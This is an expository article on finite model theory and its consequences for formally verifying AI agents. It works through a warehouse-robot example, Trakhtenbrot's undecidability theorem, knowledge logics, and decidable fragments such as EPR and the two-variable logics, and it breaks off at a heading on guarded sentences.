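# What finite model theory implies for verifying reasoning in AI agents

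## Finite structures and the questions a verifier can ask

Finite model theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies finite structures. A structure, such as a road map or a personnel database, is a set of objects together with named relations on them. Researchers ask what a formal language can express about finite structures and how much computation it takes to check whether a given sentence is true in one.

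Formally verifying an AI agent means proving that its conclusions follow from its records, or that its plans never lead into a forbidden state, rather than testing it on samples. When the agent's domain is finite, these become questions about finite structures. For many such questions, logicians have worked out whether any algorithm can settle them and how much computation that takes.

Gurevich (2023), in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory*, dates finite model theory as a separate research area to the 1970s and doubts that it would have become one without databases. Edgar Codd had observed that a structure can adequately represent a database. Unlike the structures of pure mathematics, which are normally fixed, Codd's databases change as employees join, leave or get a raise. An agent's record of its surroundings is also a database that changes.

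### A warehouse as a finite structure

Consider a robot that moves stock around a warehouse. Three relation symbols are enough to describe a simple one. At(x, y) means that item x is at place y, Link(x, y) means that the robot can drive directly from place x to place y, and Fragile(x) means what it looks like. Fagin (1993), in *Finite-model theory*, calls such a list of symbols a language. A structure over the language is a set of objects, the domain, with one actual relation for each symbol. Here is a very small warehouse:

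- Domain: crate, vase, dock, aisle, shelf
- At: (crate, dock), (vase, shelf)
- Link: (dock, aisle), (aisle, dock), (aisle, shelf)
- Fragile: vase

Nothing in the definition of a structure stops At from putting the vase in two places, or the dock inside the crate. Restrictions of that sort come in as sentences, and the usual language for them is first-order logic. Its simplest formulas apply a relation symbol to variables, as in Link(x, y), or equate two variables, as in x = y. Larger formulas come from joining smaller ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and from the quantifiers ∀x, "for every object x", and ∃x, "there is an object x". The quantifiers range over objects only, never over sets of objects or over relations. A formula in which a quantifier governs every variable is a sentence, and a sentence is either true or false in a given structure. Three examples:

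- The tracking rule, ∀x (Fragile(x) → ∃y At(x, y)): every fragile object is somewhere.
- The one-place rule, ∀x ∀y ∀z ((At(x, y) ∧ At(x, z)) → y = z): nothing is in two places.
- The exit rule, ∀x ∀y (At(x, y) → ∃z Link(y, z)): every place that holds something has a way out.

A verifier evaluates the tracking rule by checking each of the five objects. Only the vase is fragile, and the shelf works as y, so the rule is true. The one-place rule is also true. The exit rule is false because it fails when x is the vase and y is the shelf. No link leads out of the shelf, so none of the five objects can serve as z. Either the robot can get stuck there or somebody forgot to record the way back. The verifier can't determine which by logic alone, because it evaluates the rule on the recorded structure, not the building.

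Weights and battery levels are harder to represent in a finite structure, because arithmetic uses infinitely many numbers. To handle them, Gurevich and Erich Grädel defined "metafinite" structures, which consist of a finite part, an infinite part such as the real numbers with their arithmetic, and functions that assign numbers to the objects in the finite part. Quantifiers range only over the finite part, and many results of finite model theory still hold for these structures.

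### Four questions

Someone verifying the robot can ask at least four different questions about a sentence, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same question.

- Model checking: is the sentence true in this structure?
- Bounded validity: is it true in every structure with at most n objects?
- Finite validity: is it true in every finite structure?
- Consequence: is it true in every structure in which certain other sentences, the premises, are true?

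Model checking suits an operator with one warehouse and today's stock record. A manufacturer who sells the robot to warehouses of up to n objects needs to check bounded validity, and one who sets no limit on the number of objects needs to check finite validity. When the robot has drawn a conclusion from its rules and records, the verifier checks whether the conclusion is a consequence of those rules and records.

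The one-place rule is not valid by itself, since some structures break it. The sentences worth testing for validity are conditionals of the form "if the layout rules hold, then so does this safety property." Consequence from finitely many premises is a case of validity, because a conclusion follows from them exactly when the sentence "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* states that a formula is valid if and only if its negation is not satisfiable, meaning that the negation is true in no structure. A verifier who wants to establish a safety property can therefore search for a counterexample, which is a structure where the layout rules hold and the property fails.

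For model checking, an algorithm comes straight from the meaning of the quantifiers: try every object for every variable. With k nested quantifiers and n objects there are at most nᵏ combinations. The one-place rule takes 125 checks in the small warehouse and 10¹² in one with 10,000 objects, which is slow, but the procedure always halts with the right answer. A question for which some algorithm does that is decidable. (Complexity theorists distinguish data complexity, where only the structure grows, from combined complexity, where the sentence counts as input too.)

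Bounded validity is decidable because there are only finitely many structures on the objects 0, 1, …, n − 1, so an algorithm can list them all, do the same for the smaller sizes, and check the sentence in each. But there are so many structures that this method is impractical beyond a handful of objects. One binary relation on n objects contains or omits each of n² pairs, which gives 2 to the power n² possible relations: 512 for three objects, about 34 million for five, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for ten. A computer that checked a billion structures a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the ten-object case. The warehouse language, with two binary relations and one unary, allows 2²¹⁰ structures on ten objects, or about 10⁶³. Many of these differ only in the names of the objects, but ten objects have just 3.6 million renamings, so even for the single relation more than 10²³ different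 cases remain.

Without a bound on n, the listing never ends, and it matters whether "every structure" includes infinite ones. Suppose all the objects are stops on a conveyor system, and Link(x, y) means that a belt runs from x to y. The premises are that exactly one belt leaves each stop and that no two belts arrive at the same stop. In a finite system, it follows that a belt arrives at every stop, because n belts arrive at n different stops, which is all of them. This doesn't follow if there are infinitely many stops, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a belt from each to the next. Both premises hold, but no belt arrives at stop 0. This example adapts one about functions in Otto's *Finite Model Theory* (2005). A theorem prover for ordinary first-order logic will therefore never derive the conveyor conclusion from these premises, although it holds in every system anyone could build. Anything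 the prover does derive from the premises is true in every structure that satisfies them, including the finite ones.

Finite model theory became separate from classical model theory because of differences like this one. Classical model theory relies on tools such as the compactness theorem, by which a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset has one. Fagin shows that this fails for finite models, using the set of sentences "there is at least 1 object", "there are at least 2 objects", and so on. Every finite subset has a finite model, but the whole set has no finite model. According to Fagin, almost none of the key classical theorems carry over to finite structures, and for a long time few logicians minded, because they studied the foundations of mathematics, where the infinite causes the problems. Gurevich recalls this problem arising at a 1982 conference, where Moshe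 Vardi used a classical theorem to prove a result about databases. When asked whether these databases might be infinite, Vardi said yes, and Gurevich went home and constructed a counterexample to the theorem for finite structures.

Every finite structure, and no infinite one, has a single first-order sentence that is true only in that structure and its renamed copies. A verifier can therefore use the robot's entire stock record as one premise, which makes model checking an easy special case of checking logical consequence.

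### What the robot does not know, and what it does next

So far the structure has described the warehouse as it is, or as somebody recorded it, but a robot with imperfect sensors can be unsure which of several such descriptions is correct. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the standard treatment of this uncertainty, which uses Kripke structures. A Kripke structure consists of a set of possible worlds, the basic facts that hold at each world, and a relation for each agent that connects two worlds when the agent cannot tell them apart with the information it has. Agent i knows p at a world s, written Kᵢp, if p is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out at s.

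The chapter's first example has three worlds and is easy to adapt to the warehouse. Let p be "the vase is on the shelf". A tag reader on the shelf reports the vase's presence to robot 1 over an unreliable network, and robot 2 is looking at the vase.

| World | Vase | Report to robot 1 | Robot 1 cannot rule out | Robot 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | on the shelf | lost | s, t | s, u |
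| t | at the dock | none sent | s, t | t |
| u | on the shelf | received | u | s, u |

At s the vase is on the shelf. Robot 2 knows this, but robot 1 does not, because it cannot tell s from t, where p is false. Robot 1 does know that robot 2 knows where the vase is, because this is true at both s and t, so it could ask robot 2. Robot 2 does not know whether robot 1 has heard where the vase is. The vase is in the same place at s and u, but the worlds differ because robot 1 knows p only at u. A list of item locations is therefore not enough to describe a situation with more than one agent.

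A Kripke structure with finitely many worlds is itself a finite structure. The worlds are its objects, the facts are unary relations, and each agent's uncertainty is a binary relation. Write R₁ for robot 1's relation and P for the set of worlds where p holds. Then K₁p is true at x exactly when ∀y (R₁(x, y) → P(y)) is true. Checking a claim about knowledge is therefore model checking again, and *Epistemic Skills* (2025) gives an algorithm for it that runs in time polynomial in the size of the input. But the input can be enormous. If the robot has lost track of 20 items, each of which may be in any of 10 places, there are 10²⁰ worlds.

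The definition also idealises knowledge. A robot that knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them, because the conclusion holds at every world where the premises do. *A Model for Knowledge* compares this to the knowledge of a perfect reasoner. For a real robot, Kᵢp is best read as the claim that the robot's information implies p, whether or not its software has derived p. Under this definition, an agent can never rule out the actual world, so it cannot know anything false. Modelling mistaken beliefs requires a relation that can exclude the actual world.

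A finite structure can describe behaviour over time if its objects are states of the whole system, including the position of the robot and every item, and an additional relation connects state s to state t whenever one action can lead from s to t. The behaviour it describes can be endless, because the connections may form cycles. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) combines time and knowledge by giving each agent an observation at every state. In the simplest case, an agent cannot distinguish two states at which it observes the same thing. Several programs, including MCK and MCMAS, check formulas about time and knowledge in such models. Researchers first tried to verify systems by proving theorems in logics of knowledge. That approach attracted little attention, partly because some of the logics are inherently so complex, according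 to *Logic Column 19* (2007), and interest then moved to model checking.

### Decidable, listable and affordable

Complexity classes sort decidable problems by what the best algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of the length n of the input. The ones that matter for verification are these, with k standing for any fixed number:

- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in at most about nᵏ steps (polynomial time).
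- NP: problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: problems that an algorithm can solve in at most about 2 to the power nᵏ steps (exponential time).
- NEXPTIME: problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution, itself perhaps exponentially long, in exponential time.
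- EXPSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class contains the one before it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, and NP is provably smaller than NEXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

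Searching for a warehouse with n objects that violates a fixed rule is a typical NP problem. There are astronomically many candidates, but each takes only about n² bits per binary relation to write down, and checking one is quick. Whether P and NP differ was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no proof would come in his lifetime. He added that even if they do differ, programs for the best-known NP-complete problem, the satisfiability of propositional formulas, may work well on the cases people care about. NP-completeness is therefore a warning about the worst case, and it doesn't rule out solving the cases a verifier meets in practice.

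Some questions lie outside all these classes because they are undecidable. A set of sentences is recursively enumerable if a mechanical procedure can list its members so that each one eventually appears. This is weaker than decidability, because a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never. If a set and its complement are both recursively enumerable, the set is decidable, since one can run both procedures in parallel until a given sentence appears in one of the lists.

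Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 provides a proof system that yields exactly the first-order sentences true in all structures, so a machine can list these sentences by listing proofs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed a few years later that no machine can list the sentences that fail in some structure. Over finite structures, the situation is reversed. A machine can list the sentences that fail in some finite structure by checking all finite structures in turn, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no machine can list the sentences true in all of them, which also rules out a complete proof system for those sentences. A manufacturer who uses this search to look for a violation of a safety rule for warehouses of every size will therefore eventually find one if the rule can fail, but otherwise the search may run forever.

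## Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the loss of complete proof systems

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved the theorem in a doctoral thesis at the Kiev Mathematical Institute and published it in 1950. Trakhtenbrot, in *From Logic to Theoretical Computer Science*, describes it as the finite version of Church's theorem. In the terms used here:

> If a first-order language has a relation symbol that takes two or more arguments, then no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence in that language has a finite model.

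For the warehouse robot, the relation Link alone is enough for the theorem to apply. Nakamura (2026), in *The Undecidability of FO3 and the Calculus of Relations with Just One Binary Relation*, reports that the problem stays undecidable even on floor plans where no place connects to more than three others. Nakamura also proves that finite validity is undecidable for sentences with one binary relation, three variables and no equality sign. Finite validity becomes decidable with two variables or with only unary relations.

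The theorem rules out a single method that halts with the right answer for every sentence. It does not show that any particular sentence is impossible to settle, and a verifier may well prove that a given safety rule holds in all finite warehouses.

### From a machine's run to a finite structure

The standard proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, a head that sits on one cell, and finitely many states. Its instructions specify what to write, where to move and which state to enter, depending on the current state and the symbol under the head. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts after starting on a tape full of 0s. The proof constructs, for each machine M, a sentence φ(M) that has a finite model exactly when M halts. An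 algorithm for finite satisfiability would then solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Take a machine that starts in state A on the first cell and has three instructions:

- In A, reading 0: write 1, move right, enter B.
- In B, reading 0: write 1, move left, enter A.
- In A, reading 1: write 0, move right, enter Stop.

It halts after three steps, and a small grid records the whole run:

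| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Head on | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cell 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cell 1 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | cell 0 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | cell 1 | Stop |

This grid is a finite structure. Its objects are the numbers 0 to 3, and each serves as both a time and a cell. Its relations are x < y, One(t, p) for "cell p holds 1 at time t", Head(t, p) for "the head is on cell p at time t", and A(t), B(t) and Stop(t) for the state at time t.

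The sentence φ(M) joins five claims with "and":

1. The relation < arranges all the objects in a line.
2. At every time the head is on exactly one cell and the machine is in exactly one state.
3. At the first time the head is on the first cell, the state is A and every cell holds 0.
4. Every time except the last has a next time, and the machine gets from one to the other by carrying out one of its instructions.
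5. There is a last time, and the state is then Stop.

All of this is expressible in first-order logic. "y comes next after x", or Next(x, y), abbreviates x < y ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y). If t′ is the next time after t, this formula describes the machine carrying out its first instruction between them:

A(t) ∧ B(t′) ∧ ∃p ∃p′ (Head(t, p) ∧ ¬One(t, p) ∧ One(t′, p) ∧ Next(p, p′) ∧ Head(t′, p′)) ∧ ∀q (¬Head(t, q) → (One(t, q) ↔ One(t′, q)))

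Here ↔ means "exactly when", so the last part requires every cell away from the head to keep its symbol. The encoding follows Dan Suciu's lecture slides *Finite Model Theory* (2018). Lanzinger writes out every clause of a similar encoding in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (2024).

If M halts after T steps, we can fill in the grid for times 0 to T and cells 0 to T. The head starts on cell 0 and moves at most one cell per step, so it never leaves the grid. All five claims hold, so φ(M) has a finite model with T + 1 objects.

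Now suppose φ(M) has a finite model. By claim 1, its objects form a line, so we can number them 0, 1, …, T. Row 0 shows the machine's starting position, by claim 3, and each later row follows from the one before it by a legal instruction, by claim 4. Row t therefore shows the machine after t steps. By claim 5, the state in row T is Stop, so M halts. A simple program can write φ(M) from the instructions of M, which completes the argument.

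In his own proof, Trakhtenbrot defined algorithms in terms of checking sentences in finite structures, rather than using an existing machine model.

### The single relation, and a machine-checked proof

The sentence φ(M) uses several relation symbols, but the theorem needs only one. We can therefore replace each fact with a small pattern of links. For every fact One(t, p), we add a few extra objects and link them to t and p in a pattern reserved for One. Each of the other relations, such as Head, gets its own pattern. We then rewrite the sentence to refer to these patterns instead of the old relations. Libkin (2004), a standard textbook, leaves this step as an exercise.

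*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) verifies the theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Of the little over 10,000 lines, more than 4,000 reduce richer languages to a single binary relation, while the encoding at the start takes fewer than 500.

Kirst and Larchey-Wendling also avoided Turing machines, which are cumbersome to formalise, and began from Post's correspondence problem. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of strings, whether some sequence of the pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the left halves as along the right halves. The pairs 0/01 and 10/0 have a solution, because taking them in that order gives 010 on both sides. No algorithm can decide this for every list. They turn each list into a sentence about strings up to some length, and that sentence has a finite model exactly when the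 list has a solution.

Their result sharpens the theorem by classifying the languages for which finite satisfiability is decidable. It is undecidable if the language has a relation symbol with at least two arguments, or a unary relation symbol and a function symbol with at least two arguments. If no symbol takes more than one argument, it is decidable, given a way to tell the symbols apart. They also derive that separation logic, a language for reasoning about how programs use memory, is undecidable, so the theorem applies to reasoning about the robot's software as well as its warehouse.

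### What follows from the theorem

The sentences φ(M) also show why no machine can list the finitely valid sentences. Suppose one could. Given any Turing machine M, we could run M while watching the list for ¬φ(M). If M halts, we see the run end. If M never halts, φ(M) has no finite model, so ¬φ(M) is finitely valid and eventually appears on the list. Either way, we would find out whether M halts, which would solve the halting problem.

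It follows that finite validity has no complete proof system. In any proof system a machine can check whether a text is a correct proof, so it can go through all texts in order and list everything the system proves. If the system proves only finitely valid sentences, it must therefore miss some of them. In particular, there is a machine M that never halts although the system has no proof of ¬φ(M). Adding ¬φ(M) as an axiom closes that gap, but the same argument applies to the enlarged system. (Weaker languages can escape this, and the standard logics of knowledge keep a complete proof system.)

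No program can decide, for every pair of rules, whether the two agree in every finite warehouse. A sentence has no finite model exactly when it is equivalent, over finite structures, to a contradiction such as ∃x (Fragile(x) ∧ ¬Fragile(x)). A program that could compare any two rules could therefore decide finite satisfiability, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out. Lanzinger similarly concludes that no database optimiser can recognise every query that returns nothing on every database.

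The theorem also implies that no algorithm can calculate, from the length of a rule, how large a warehouse one has to examine to test it. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every finitely satisfiable sentence of length n had a model with at most f(n) objects. One could then decide finite satisfiability by computing f(n) and checking all structures up to that size, which contradicts the theorem. Some short sentences φ(M) have only extremely large finite models, because every finite model of φ(M) has exactly one more object than M takes steps, and some short programs run for an extremely long time before they halt.

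Even where a computable bound on model size exists, a sentence's smallest model can be large. For example, 30 unary labels on each object can serve as the digits of a binary number. A sentence of modest length can then require an object numbered 0 and, for every object whose digits are not all 1, another object with the next number. Its smallest model has 2³⁰ objects, a little over a billion. Testing the negation of this sentence on structures of up to a million objects would therefore find no counterexample.

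The failure of compactness rules out a complete proof system for consequences of infinitely many premises, and showing this doesn't require Turing machines. No finite structure satisfies all the sentences "there are at least n objects", such as ∃x ∃y ∃z (x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z) for n = 3. Over finite structures, the full set therefore implies every sentence, including contradictions. But a proof uses only finitely many premises, and no finite subset of these sentences implies a contradiction. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a complete system even for single sentences with no premises.

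### Why excluding infinite structures makes proof harder

Finite validity is harder to prove than validity in all structures, for which Gödel's system is complete. Restricting validity to finite structures leaves fewer possible counterexamples, so more sentences count as valid, and a complete system has to prove all of them. The extra sentences are true only because the domain is finite, like the conclusion that a belt arrives at every stop of the conveyor.

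An ordinary theorem prover can't take "the domain is finite" as a premise, because no first-order sentence expresses it. If some sentence F were true in exactly the finite structures, we could combine it with the sentences "there are at least n objects" for every n. Every finite subset of these sentences would have a model, so by compactness, which holds when infinite structures are allowed, the whole set would have one too. This is impossible, because that model would have to be finite to satisfy F and infinite to satisfy the other sentences.

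As Lanzinger describes, if M never halts, φ(M) has an infinite model but no finite one. The infinite model contains the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus one further time that comes after all of them. The machine runs forever through the numbered times, and its state at the extra time is Stop. φ(M) allows this because the extra time does not immediately follow any other, so no instruction has to lead to it. The sentence ¬φ(M) is therefore true in every finite structure but false in an infinite one, so a sound prover for ordinary first-order logic will never derive it.

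A small change to φ(M) gives Church's theorem instead. The new sentence replaces claim 5 with "the state is never Stop" and requires a next time after every time. If M halts after T steps, any structure that satisfies the other claims must reproduce those steps and arrive at Stop, so the new sentence has no model and its negation is valid. If M runs forever, the endless run is a model. So over all structures, the negation is valid exactly when M halts, and a proof can follow the run step by step until it ends. Over finite structures, ¬φ(M) is valid exactly when M never halts, and there is no general way to establish that with finite evidence. Trakhtenbrot notes that the finite problem is undecidable "in a technically different way" from the general one.

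A verifier can still run a first-order prover and a search for finite counterexamples in parallel. This procedure halts on every valid sentence, meaning one that is true in all structures, and on every sentence that fails in a finite structure. It runs forever on the remaining sentences, which fail only in infinite structures. Any program that always halts will make mistakes outside that remaining group, either rejecting a valid sentence or accepting one with a finite counterexample. This follows from a result that Trakhtenbrot published in 1953. MacTutor's *Boris Avraamovich Trakhtenbrot* records that the valid sentences and the finitely refutable ones are recursively inseparable, which means that no decidable set contains all of the former and none of the latter.

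### The argument from a finite world

An engineer might answer that none of this can matter to a robot in a real building. The argument would go like this:

1. The agent's world contains only finitely many objects.
2. An algorithm can decide whether any first-order sentence is true in a given finite structure.
3. Therefore an algorithm can decide every first-order question about the agent's world.

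Premise 1 is reasonable for a warehouse of items and places. Premise 2 requires both a finite list of objects and a way to compute which relations hold between them. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling had to make the second requirement explicit in Coq. A warehouse's contents are finite even if nobody has recorded them, but an algorithm can't evaluate a rule without those records. With a complete stock record, both premises hold, and an algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is true in the warehouse. Bounded validity is decidable too.

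The conclusion fails for a manufacturer who wants a guarantee for warehouses of every size. Each warehouse is finite, but there is no largest possible one. The argument is invalid because the fact that every warehouse has a finite size doesn't imply that there is a finite size no warehouse exceeds.

A single robot in a single building can face the same problem. Suppose it has the layout rules and part of the stock record, but no upper limit on the number of items and places. A conclusion follows from this information if it holds in every finite warehouse consistent with it, and these include warehouses of every sufficiently large size. So even though the robot's own warehouse is finite, no algorithm can decide in general which conclusions follow.

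The engineer can reply that physics limits the number of objects, since the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and no warehouse will hold more objects than that. A fixed limit does make validity decidable in principle. It also restores a complete proof system, because "there are at most n objects" is a first-order sentence for any particular n. A verifier can add that sentence to the premises, and Gödel's system then proves everything that follows from them.

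A decidable problem may still be infeasible, however, because the procedure can take too long to be useful. Suppose the limit is much tighter, at one million objects. The direct way to write "there are at most a million objects" is to state that among any 1,000,001 choices two coincide, which takes about 500 billion equations. A single binary relation on a million objects can take 2 to the power 10¹² forms, a number with about 300 billion digits. There are much better methods than listing them all, and they often succeed on rules that people care about, but a limit on the number of objects doesn't guarantee that they will.

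If the limit on model size is as large as 10⁸⁰ objects, deciding whether a sentence has a model within it is provably infeasible in the worst case. The sentence φ(M) has a model with at most n objects exactly when M halts in fewer than n steps. If a Turing machine H could decide this for n = 10⁸⁰ and every M, always in far fewer than n steps, we could build a machine D that writes down its own sentence φ(D) and runs H on it. D would loop forever if H's output was that D halts in fewer than n steps, and halt at once otherwise. H's output for D would then be wrong, so H can't exist. Any Turing machine that decides every sentence correctly must take roughly 10⁸⁰ steps on some of them.

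Even when a size limit is known, proving a claim for every finite size can be easier than checking every case up to the limit. The counting argument for the conveyor takes one line and covers any finite number of stops, whereas checking all possible conveyors with a million stops would be infeasible. A verifier who knows the size of the largest warehouse may therefore still be better off looking for a general proof, although no search method is guaranteed to find one.

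## Fragments of first-order logic in which finite satisfiability is decidable

A verifier can guarantee an answer about every sentence it accepts if it accepts only sentences from a suitable fragment of first-order logic. A fragment is the set of first-order sentences that meet some restriction on their form. It has the finite model property if every satisfiable sentence in it has a finite model.

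In such a fragment, the previous section's procedure, which runs a theorem prover alongside a search through finite structures, always halts. If a sentence φ has no model, the prover eventually finds a proof of ¬φ. Otherwise φ has a finite model, and the search eventually reaches it. *On Semantic Generalizations of the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Class with Finite or Co-finite Spectra* (2010) decides a class of sentences by interleaving the two searches. Satisfiability and finite satisfiability are also equivalent in such a fragment, so an ordinary theorem prover can prove everything that is true in all finite structures.

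The double search gives no advance estimate of how long it will take. A computable bound on model size provides one, because the verifier can stop once it has checked all structures up to the bound. Such a bound is enough to decide finite satisfiability even in a fragment without the finite model property.

Three short sentences about an order in which the robot visits places show what a fragment has to exclude:

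- ∀x ¬Before(x, x): no place comes before itself.
- ∀x ∀y ∀z ((Before(x, y) ∧ Before(y, z)) → Before(x, z)): the order is transitive.
- ∀x ∃y Before(x, y): every place comes before some other.

In a finite structure, an endless sequence in which each element comes before the next must eventually repeat an element, and by transitivity that element comes before itself. Irreflexivity, transitivity and the condition that every element has a later one can therefore hold together only in infinite structures, so no fragment with the finite model property can express all three. The exists-forall fragment cannot express the last condition, and the two-variable, guarded and fluted fragments cannot express transitivity.

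### Exists-forall sentences

The Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey fragment, which verification engineers call EPR for "effectively propositional", consists of sentences of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers. It allows constants, which name particular objects such as the dock, but not function symbols. The one-place rule is in EPR, but the tracking rule is not because its ∃ comes after its ∀.

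According to *On the Expressive Completeness of Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Separation Logic* (2018), a satisfiable sentence with k existential quantifiers has a model with at most k objects, or one object if k is 0. Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017), in *Paxos Made EPR*, add the constants to the count. Suppose a manufacturer adopts these rules for warehouses of every size:

- One-place rule: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((At(x, y) ∧ At(x, z)) → y = z).
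- Two-way rule: ∀x ∀y (Link(x, y) → Link(y, x)).
- Buffer rule: ∀x ∀y ((Fragile(x) ∧ At(x, y)) → ¬Link(y, dock)). No fragile item is at a place with a direct link to the dock.

Does it follow that the robot cannot meet a fragile item on its first drive out of the dock? A counterexample would be a structure where the rules hold and this sentence is true as well:

∃x ∃y (Fragile(x) ∧ At(x, y) ∧ Link(dock, y))

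There is one constant and there are two existential quantifiers, so the bound is three objects.

A warehouse with 10,000 objects shows why three are enough. If it is a counterexample, some fragile item a is at a place b, and a link leads from the dock to b. If we delete everything except the dock, a and b, and keep the relations among these three, the violation remains. The rules also still hold, because each rule must hold for every choice of objects, and any choice from the three was already a choice from the 10,000. Every counterexample therefore contains one with at most three objects, so ruling out counterexamples of that size rules them out at every size.

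Two binary relations and one unary relation on three objects allow 2²¹ structures, and any of the three objects can be the dock. Including smaller sizes, there are about 6.3 million cases, which a laptop can check in seconds. None is a counterexample, so the property holds in every warehouse. If the manufacturer drops the two-way rule, the search finds a counterexample in which the vase is on the shelf and a one-way link leads from the dock to the shelf.

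This argument fails if the premises include the tracking rule, which says that every fragile object is at some place. If b is itself fragile, say a glass cabinet, the deletion may remove the only place where b stands. The rule can still be used as a conclusion, because its negation, ∃x (Fragile(x) ∧ ∀y ¬At(x, y)), is an exists-forall sentence. In EPR, forall-exists rules like this one can therefore be proved but not assumed.

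Satisfiability in EPR is NEXPTIME-complete despite the small models, because a relation with r arguments has kʳ possible facts on k objects. When every relation has at most two arguments, as in the warehouse, polynomial memory is enough to try all the models. *Succinct Definitions in the First Order Theory of Graphs* recounts Frank Ramsey's result that if an exists-forall sentence has a model above a certain computable size, it has models of every size above that threshold. So if a fault is possible in a warehouse above the threshold, it is also possible at every larger size.

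Padon and colleagues allow some rules of the form "every x has a y" by dividing the objects into sorts, such as items and places. They draw an arrow from one sort to another whenever an ∃ over the second lies within the scope of a ∀ over the first. If the arrows form no cycle, the finite model property still holds. The tracking rule produces only an arrow from items to places, so it is acceptable as a premise. In the example, it adds one possible object, a place for a, and raises the bound to four. The exit rule produces an arrow from places to places, which is a cycle.

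For such rules, Padon and colleagues introduce a new relation to replace the existential formula. The user writes HasExit(y) instead of ∃z Link(y, z), and a program checks that the replacement is sound and generates the code that keeps HasExit up to date. Padon and colleagues used this method to verify the safety of Paxos, a protocol by which unreliable computers agree on a value, for any number of computers. The user still has to find the right relations and rewrite the rules.

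*Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) permits a cycle on one sort under certain restrictions. Some sentences in the resulting fragments have only infinite models, which the paper represents finitely with "symbolic structures". Each node of a symbolic structure stands for a possibly infinite set of integers or strings, and formulas about integers or strings define the relations. Every satisfiable sentence in these fragments has a symbolic model, and an algorithm can check whether a given symbolic structure satisfies a sentence. If no counterexample exists, there is no finite one, so the result holds for a robot with a finite domain. A symbolic counterexample may not apply to the robot, because it may describe an infinite warehouse.

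### Two variables, with and without counting

The two-variable fragment, FO², contains the first-order sentences that use only the variables x and y, with no limit on how the quantifiers nest. A sentence can reuse a variable once its old value is no longer needed, so the exit rule can be written as ∀x ∀y (At(x, y) → ∃x Link(y, x)). The tracking rule is already in FO².

A satisfiable FO² sentence has a model of size at most exponential in its length, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. Some sentences need models that large. The 30-label counter from the previous section uses only two variables, and its smallest model has over a billion objects.

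FO² cannot express the one-place rule, as the conveyor example shows. The sentences "every stop has a belt leaving it" and "some stop has no belt arriving at it" are both in FO². If FO² could also express "no two belts arrive at the same stop", which is the one-place rule with the arguments swapped, the three sentences together would have an infinite model but no finite one, contradicting the finite model property.

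The logic C² fills this gap by adding the counting quantifiers ∃≤k, ∃≥k and ∃=k to FO², for "at most", "at least" and "exactly" k objects. The one-place rule becomes ∀x ∃≤1 y At(x, y), and an author can also limit each shelf to 40 items. But C² can express the conveyor sentences, so it lacks the finite model property, meaning that a C² sentence can be satisfiable without having a finite model. The double search never ends on the conveyor sentences because there is neither a proof of their negation nor a finite model.

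Both problems are still decidable. Pratt-Hartmann's *Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with (Binary Coded) Counting Quantifiers* shows that both are in NEXPTIME even when the numbers are written in binary. Binary notation keeps a limit on domain size short. "There are at most a million objects" takes a twenty-digit binary number instead of 500 billion equations. A verifier using C² must use a procedure for finite satisfiability, since one for unrestricted satisfiability would reject the conveyor conclusion.

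*Analysis of logics with arithmetic* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2025) shows how to compute a description of all the combinations of set sizes that a C² formula allows in finite structures. For a formula about a warehouse, the description would give the possible numbers of fragile items, places and so on. It has exponential size, so the smallest finite model has at most doubly exponential size. The description also makes it possible to add constraints on totals, such as "at most half of the items are fragile", without losing decidability.

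Finite satisfiability is also decidable for rules that do arithmetic on an object's neighbours, such as "every place has at least as many links in as links out". The problem is EXPTIME-complete, whereas the previous upper bound was 3NEXPTIME (nondeterministic triply exponential time). It becomes undecidable if the sums can range over objects unrelated to the one in question. To keep the problem decidable, rules can therefore compare the links at each place, but can't count the places to which it has no link.

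### Guarded and triguarded sentences

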